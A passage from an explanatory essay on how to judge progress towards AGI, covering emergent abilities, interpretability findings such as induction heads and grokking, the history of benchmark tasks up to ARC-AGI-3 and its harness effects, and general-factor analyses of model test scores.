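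Later experiments showed that scoring could not explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were difficult exams and mathematics problems, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The probability that models gave to the correct exam answers showed the same threshold. Because this probability varies continuously, it can't create the kind of jump Schaeffer and colleagues described.

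Luck in training can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, some networks mostly succeeded, others mostly failed and few were in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden leap. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. They also found two clusters when they retrained a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, randomising its final layers each time.

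If large models behave in the same way, the best possible forecast for some abilities is a probability. Nobody has checked, because laboratories can't afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading model. Forecasting individual abilities is already hard in practice. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests and found that scores on only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, fell or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast test scores from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's predictions beat those of a standard curve by 44% on average across 66 tasks.

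*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how artificial networks work, concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some sudden jumps in ability but not all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

How much sudden jumps in performance matter for forecasting AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Jumps on individual tasks tend to even out in a broad average, so progress should look fairly smooth under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which averages ten abilities. If a definition requires one particular ability, such as learning new skills, AGI could arrive abruptly.

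### Induction heads and learning from examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. It resembles what Chollet means by intelligence, so a structure responsible for it would be a promising sign of generality. Researchers knew that GPT-3 had this ability before *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism for it.

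The mechanism uses attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. Suppose that a story mentions "Professor Okafor" and that the word "Professor" appears again a page later. In the simplest version:

1. A head in an early layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so the position of "Okafor" now holds the information that "Professor" came just before.
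2. At the second "Professor", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position with that record and finds "Okafor".
3. The induction head then raises the probability that the next word is "Okafor".

Induction heads work even on sequences of random words, because they match positions and don't depend on what the words mean. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly just as induction heads formed. When the team altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models made the measure worse.

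*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find the function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

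Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads badly damaged the models' ability to learn tasks from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads, as long as the best function-vector heads stayed in place. Induction heads mattered more for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, so much of the conflict came from using one name for two abilities. The two kinds of head are still related, since many function-vector heads began training as induction heads.

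*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the main result in three kinds of model, but found that the balance depends on a model's design. Models that gained layers during training, or that ran the same layers several times, relied more on induction heads than a standard model did. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identified other heads that help induction heads by comparing the contexts in which a word has appeared. Removing these heads impaired in-context learning in every model tested. In-context learning therefore depends on several components working together, and an inspector who looked only for induction heads could easily misjudge a model's capacity for it.

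None of these heads is a good sign of general intelligence. Yin and Steinhardt found both main types in a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Induction heads also form in two-layer transformers trained only on an artificial language of random symbols. A network with these heads can use its context in a particular way, which is useful in both general and narrow systems.

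### Hidden progress before a network generalises

Some networks memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time and then suddenly learn the underlying rule, a pattern called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small transformer during this delay. Its task was modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two.

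The network had learned to add by rotation. As *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the team's companion page, explains, it turns the numbers a and b into angles, combines them and scores each possible answer c by

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where w is a multiple of a full turn divided by P, the number of hours on the clock. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock with w = 30°, nine plus five gives a score of 1 for two o'clock, but three o'clock is close behind at 0.87. With w = 150°, two o'clock still scores 1 and three o'clock scores −0.87. The network adds up the scores from several such frequencies, so the right answer stands out.

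Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies they had identified in the network to measure its hidden progress in two ways. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it keeps only those frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory. Both changed gradually well before performance on new examples suddenly improved. Removing the key frequencies from the finished network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

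This is unusually complete evidence that a structure produces an ability, but the ability is a single narrow skill. The researchers also had to study the finished network before they could calculate either measure, so they explained the jump after it had happened. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that reveal hidden progress on several such tasks without analysis of each task, but they are harder to interpret. Something similar may happen in large models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a language model can keep getting better at new problems after its training loss has levelled off, because it keeps learning structures that many training examples can share. If so, loss is an incomplete guide to a model's abilities.

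In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when induction would appear in 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. The warning sign was the formation of an early-layer head that records the previous word, which an induction head needs. This head typically formed 975 training steps before induction appeared, usually about 15% of the time between the start of training and induction's appearance. Howe fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to 20 new networks of two kinds, and induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them.

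Howe also designed a language in which knowing the previous word was useful in itself. In that language, the warning sign appeared in all ten networks that could never develop induction. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early change in behaviour. Another of Howe's warning signs, which required no knowledge of the task, looked excellent at first but gave false alarms in a fresh test. This is a reason to be cautious about other all-purpose measures until someone tests them on networks that never acquire the ability.

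Howe's method works when researchers already know which ability to expect and which component it needs. In snapshots of OLMo-2, a public language model, the warning head was present after a billion training tokens, when the model still could not copy repeated sequences. Nobody has a list of the components that must form before general intelligence appears, so researchers can't yet use the method to warn of AGI.

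### Components that serve many tasks

A structure behind general intelligence would presumably contribute to many kinds of task. Several recent studies have found components that work across different forms of the same task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) located neurons that language models use for arithmetic in symbols, words and computer code. Keeping only these neurons in the relevant late layers preserved nearly all the models' performance, and performance collapsed quickly when they were removed. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that neurons active in several human languages have become more important in successive generations of models. These are signs of abstraction, but not necessarily of general intelligence, because arithmetic is one skill in any notation, and a translation program might also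 benefit from neurons that work the same way in different languages.

Sharing across different tasks is harder to establish. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six instruction-following tasks and found a similar pattern in each, with attention heads routing information and neurons storing and using it. But the neurons that mattered for one task usually helped most with that task. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) disabled neurons that language models share with models that also handle images. Three image models then scored zero on every test, while disabling the same number of random neurons lowered scores only moderately. The models had probably stopped giving usable answers, since guessing would score about half on a yes-or-no test. If a model needs these neurons to answer at all, they are essential for its intelligence but not a sign of it, like the thalamus in a person.

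The most direct comparison with the brain is Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. Each problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

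$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}$$

where z is the neuron's activity on each version and the gradient is how strongly the model's answer depends on that activity.

The most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the alternative version of that task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Training had therefore produced specialised parts that nobody designed, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's account of intelligence.

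The study found no counterpart to the brain's multiple-demand network, meaning no group of neurons that all kinds of difficult tasks relied on. Disabling the formal-reasoning neurons, the closest equivalent, reduced accuracy in other domains by only 3.0%. But the method could easily miss a general component, because it gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, however much both calculations depend on it. Han and colleagues also examined only neurons, not attention heads.

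GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that specialisation is a sign of ability, although the evidence comes from only one weak model. Specialisation also occurs in narrow systems. Han and colleagues cite a network trained only to recognise faces and objects, which developed a separate part for each.

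Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, found something closer to a general component among attention heads. They measured synergy, which is information available only from two sources together. For example, you have to see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match. In several families of models, heads in the middle layers had the most synergy, while early and late layers mostly duplicated information. The human brain has a similar pattern, with more synergy in areas for complex thought than in those for sensing and movement.

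One model in the study, Pythia-1B, had no such core at the start of training and developed one gradually, while its architecture stayed the same. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered models' mathematics performance more than adding it to random heads. In a small mathematics model, trial-and-error training raised scores more when applied to the more synergistic half of the heads than to a random half. Training on worked solutions showed no such difference.

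Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the core may be a marker of intelligence. It is a better candidate than the transformer design, because untrained networks lack the core. But Pythia-1B is a weak model, and the experiments only compared trained networks with untrained ones, so they don't show whether the core distinguishes general networks from narrow ones. A direct test would be to train a transformer of the same size on only chess games and see whether it develops the same core.

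## The record of tasks once thought to require general intelligence

Nobody has yet found a structure that reliably separates general systems from narrow ones, so people have mostly judged progress towards AGI by what AI systems can do. Since the 1950s, researchers have named tasks that they thought only a general intelligence could manage, and machines have now mastered most of the famous ones.

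### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be a program "of general intelligence", and that it might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

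Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions per second and scored them with a formula that its programmers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It chose the move that would leave it best off if Kasparov replied as well as possible. Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess in 1996, when Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", much as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. The computer scientist John McCarthy criticised the way researchers had pursued computer chess. If geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies to race, he wrote, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

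The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to treating such feats as progress towards human-level AI. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a program that does something slightly intelligent is the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer, but climbing taller trees will never get it there. The objection fits Deep Blue well, but it doesn't show that every success is of this kind. To find out, one has to look at whether the method can be extended.

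After chess, attention turned to Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead. George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* in 1997 that if a computer beat a human champion, it would be a sign that "artificial intelligence is truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In the same article, the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that such a win might take a hundred years.

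In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. One of its networks learned which moves were plausible from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo used both networks to limit its search to promising moves.

In 2017, Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the two victories. He thought Deep Blue had mostly taught people that a machine could play chess well without techniques that generalise easily. AlphaGo, by contrast, applied fairly general techniques to a particular game. He didn't expect its method to scale up to AGI, but it persuaded him that the general learning ability of the human cortex was easier to match than he had supposed. DeepMind's later AlphaZero supports the contrast, since it used a single learning algorithm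 to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. But it needed a separately trained network for each game, so each finished player was still narrow.

### Why the first successes mislead

Yudkowsky also argued that the first successes are a biased sample. People are unsure how much intelligence a task requires and how easy it is to cheat at it, so the impressive-sounding tasks that machines manage first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. AI in 1974 was not very good, so if a program did something impressive that year, the most likely explanation is that the task had an easy solution.

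An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts have a list of tasks that they think require general intelligence, and that they are right about nine tenths of them. A narrow system can do the rest. A new system, which had a 1% chance of being general, succeeds at one of the tasks. If general systems always succeed, and narrow ones succeed whenever the task allows it, the probability that the new system is general is now

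$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

It is about ten times more likely that the experts misjudged this task than that the system is general, even though the experts were usually right. If the same system succeeds at a second task from the list, and the experts' mistakes are independent, the probability that it is general rises to about 50%. A third success raises it to about 91%. Three successes by three different systems would be much weaker evidence, because each system might have used its own shortcut.

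However, the mistakes may not be independent. Chess and Go are both games with fixed rules that a computer can play against itself millions of times, so a method that works for one is likely to work for the other. Yudkowsky thought it would take the records of something like a thousand Earths to establish that a Go victory was a reliable sign that AGI was ten years away.

### AI-complete tasks

Some researchers called a task AI-complete if they thought that doing it as well as a person would require solving the central problems of AI. The term imitates "NP-complete" in computer science. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in a large class called NP, and mathematicians can prove this by converting one problem into another. Nobody has proved anything similar for an AI-complete task, so the label is only a judgement about difficulty.

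Translation was an early example. In 1960 Bar-Hillel imagined a story in which a boy finds his lost toy box and the narrator says, "The box was in the pen." The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, because it would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge. The task does require knowledge of the world, as he argued, but language models now have enough of it to handle such sentences easily.

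The computer scientist Hector Levesque and his colleagues built a test from similar sentences, which they named Winograd schemas after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The test-taker has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". In 2012 they suggested that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They also thought that "having full access to a large corpus of English text might not help much".

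By 2019, language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar sentences were scoring above 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. A team at the Allen Institute for AI wrote about 44,000 new problems and filtered out those with statistical cues to the answer. The best models scored between 59% and 79% on these, compared with 94% for people, which suggests that such cues had accounted for part of the earlier success. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later review co-written by two of the original test's creators, concluded that common-sense reasoning was still unsolved.

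The Turing test has a similar history. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and patchy knowledge. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk to a human and a machine at the same time and pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it had not. Few people took the result as proof of general intelligence, since many conversations were small talk, which an unintelligent program can often fake for five minutes.

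Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google still thinks language is special. In an interview with Musser, he suggested it is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word well requires grammar, a great deal of knowledge about the world, and sometimes reasoning. For example, a model can reliably predict what follows "17 × 24 =" only if it can multiply.

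Agüera y Arcas accepts that language and reasoning are separate in people, as patients with aphasia show, but says that language models don't cleanly separate the two. Han and colleagues' experiments count against this, because the neurons that mattered most for language tasks were mostly different from those that mattered for reasoning. His main claim could still be right, since training on text might produce several specialised parts. The bigger difficulty is that real models predict text imperfectly. A flawless predictor would need very wide abilities, but GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph without them. He therefore needs to explain how well a model must predict text to have those abilities.

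Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects that today's models need to take in the entire internet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn better from it. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. It is a good objection to calling the models efficient learners, but it would not disqualify them under a definition of intelligence based on what a system can do.

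### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six new problems each year, most of which require a written proof. Researchers who set out in 2019 to build a gold-medal system called the contest "among the ultimate grand challenges" for AI. They didn't say that winning gold would show general intelligence, but many people expected AI to take a long time to achieve it. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

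In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole exam. In 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit.

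*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a large advance with a definite limit. It argues that reasoning models do well where the training data contain enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The two conditions fit the models' successes, but the contrast with humans seems exaggerated, since medal-winning students train for years and people also reason badly about subjects they have never studied.

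### Puzzles designed to resist preparation

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to be a better test of general intelligence than chess and Winograd schemas had been. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official tests use hidden puzzles. The two people who tried the original hidden set scored 97% and 98%.

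In 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". He set no particular score as the threshold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, therefore releases a harder version of the test, now called ARC-AGI, whenever AI catches up with the old one.

Most approaches did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a network on each puzzle's own examples, and at the end of that year OpenAI's o3, a general model that writes out long chains of reasoning, scored well above that. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.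 Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the competition's winning score on it rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

A system can score fairly high even on these puzzles without general intelligence. Chollet and colleagues describe two networks that can do nothing else. One, with 7 million parameters, is thousands of times smaller than a typical language model and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The other, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20% after training only on the puzzle it was solving.

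Chollet and colleagues also suspect that the puzzles have influenced the training of leading models. They gave grids of numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Keeping the test puzzles secret gives little protection if they closely resemble the public ones, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any developer had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

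### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on harder levels. The designers tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it.

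The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a person typically needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a limit slightly above 100%. If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The test stops an AI that has used five times as many actions as a person would, so even a system that finished every level just in time would score only about 4%.

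The human standard is also more complicated than the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games might suggest. At first, h was the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a more typical standard because the original one rewarded luck. Now h is roughly the median result among people who finished the level, excluding those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

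All the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts to see why. The models often identified what an action did but failed to work out how it helped. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook games for Tetris or Frogger. Sometimes they finished a level with a wrong theory of the rules, then played the next level badly because of it.

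In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a test of simple games. This was puzzling because it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. Alberto called the score "scandalously bad and scandalously good" in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

OpenAI traced much of the problem to the harness. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of discarding it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

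A more elaborate harness did better still, reaching about 99% without changing the models' weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened and use it to plan. But the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the team used a second model to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better result.

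The foundation had kept such harnesses out of its official results because their designers can build their own understanding of the games into them, which means the scores partly measure the designers' intelligence. In the foundation's early tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at zero on another game.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise long histories.

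| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for recording where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. This is the kind of world model we would expect from the theorems.

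News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. For comparing Astra with people, though, 99.9% seems fairer. The harness used for that score gives no advice about the games and is useful for any long task, and the human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

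The foundation said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this in September. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. There was also little sign of a comparable leap elsewhere. TNW reports that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests.

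The gap between harnesses has persisted. According to Faisal, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when its reasoning is preserved and 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

### Moving goalposts

AI enthusiasts often complain that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, including those in chess and Go. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the habit by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

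Chess shows why it can be reasonable to discount a task after a machine has done it. Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, so he was right to change his mind. Discounting a success is fair when critics can explain how the machine did the task and why the method doesn't extend to others, as they could for Deep Blue and, to some extent, for the early Winograd results. It is less fair when critics assume there must have been a shortcut but can't say what it was.

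A new test can also be unfair if it demands more than ordinary people can do. So far, ordinary people have been able to do the tasks in every version of ARC-AGI. Its makers also can't be accused of changing their verdict on ARC-AGI-3 after the fact. But Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which they plan to release in early 2027, will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas, something most people rarely do. If ordinary people also find the new tasks hard, an AI's failure on them would not count against AGI by Chollet's own criterion.

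### Have the solutions become more general?

A machine's success at one task is better evidence of general intelligence if the same machine can do many others. The record shows a clear change in the range of tasks a single machine can do.

| Task | System | What else the same system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Deep Blue | Nothing |
| Go, 2016 | AlphaGo | Nothing, though its successor's learning method also worked for chess and shogi |
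| Winograd schemas, 2019 | Language models with extra training | Other language tasks, usually after more training |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Language models trained to reason | Programming, conversation and much else |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A wide range of work on a computer |

Competitors in the ARC contests have moved in the same direction. The 2020 winner relied on operations written specifically for the puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a freely available language model as a programming agent, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The agent learned each game by testing guesses and keeping notes in files, with no training on the test games. Frieder still had to adapt the system extensively, and credits the result to many separate design choices.

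Mathematics provides the most striking examples. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and that it has also beaten Pokémon FireRed and a card game released after its training data ended. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with Claude, a general model that people also use to write emails. Unlike Deep Blue, which IBM designed for chess, these models were not designed for a particular conjecture.

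By the reasoning in the earlier example, such a spread of successes in one system is much stronger evidence of generality than anything Deep Blue did. It would be stronger still if the tasks had less in common. Computers can check formal proofs, programs and game results, so developers can give a model almost unlimited practice with reliable feedback. This may be a shared shortcut, as self-play was for chess and Go. It would not so easily explain success at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing which research to pursue or running an organisation for several years.

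## Correlations between test scores and experiments on transfer

A list of famous tasks leaves out most of the evidence about which AI abilities go together. Developers and testers have run thousands of models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. If they do, a model's mathematics score may help predict how well it can program or plan.

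### Extracting a general factor

The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to estimate *g*. The simplest version works like this:

1. Rescale the scores on each test so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With K tests, the total variance is K.
2. Find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from one test-taker to another, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the general factor.
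3. Divide the variance of the general factor by K to get its share of the total.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, the weights are all equal and the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

If five tests all correlate at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would still account for 20%, because each test makes up a fifth of the variance. At a correlation of 0.5, the share falls from 75% with two tests to 54% with twelve, so a large share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

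Tests of human abilities typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut the list to 591 by removing near-duplicates and withdrawn models. The correlations among 12 tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. An average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests would imply about 75%, but their statistical model assigned some of the shared variance to a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

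Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) later found much the same thing in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

As with *g* in people, this factor only ranks the test-takers, so it doesn't show that any of the models are generally intelligent. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample averaged only 18% on a set of school arithmetic problems. Chess programs tested on openings, endgames and tactical puzzles would presumably have a strong general factor too, since the better programs would be better at all three, but they would still be narrow. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor general intelligence. Their tests included no spatial tasks, and they think the scores may reflect what the models have learned more than how well they handle new problems.

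### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined how the factor has changed over time, using four tests covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
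| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest when all the laboratories followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, and that it weakened as they began to specialise.

The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this. Even if the four tests were unrelated, a general factor extracted from only four models would account for at least half of the variance on average, by chance. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor. Easy tests could also produce a fall, because once all the leading models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with other scores.

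A better comparison uses five tests and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The general factor's share fell from 92% to 77%, which may reflect a real change. But Krakauer's significance tests show only that each group has a general factor, not that the factor is weaker in the later group.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten pairs of tests then correlated negatively, the average correlation was −0.24, and Krakauer concluded that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. But most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores has to add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −1/4 whether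 or not there is any trade-off. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### Rival explanations

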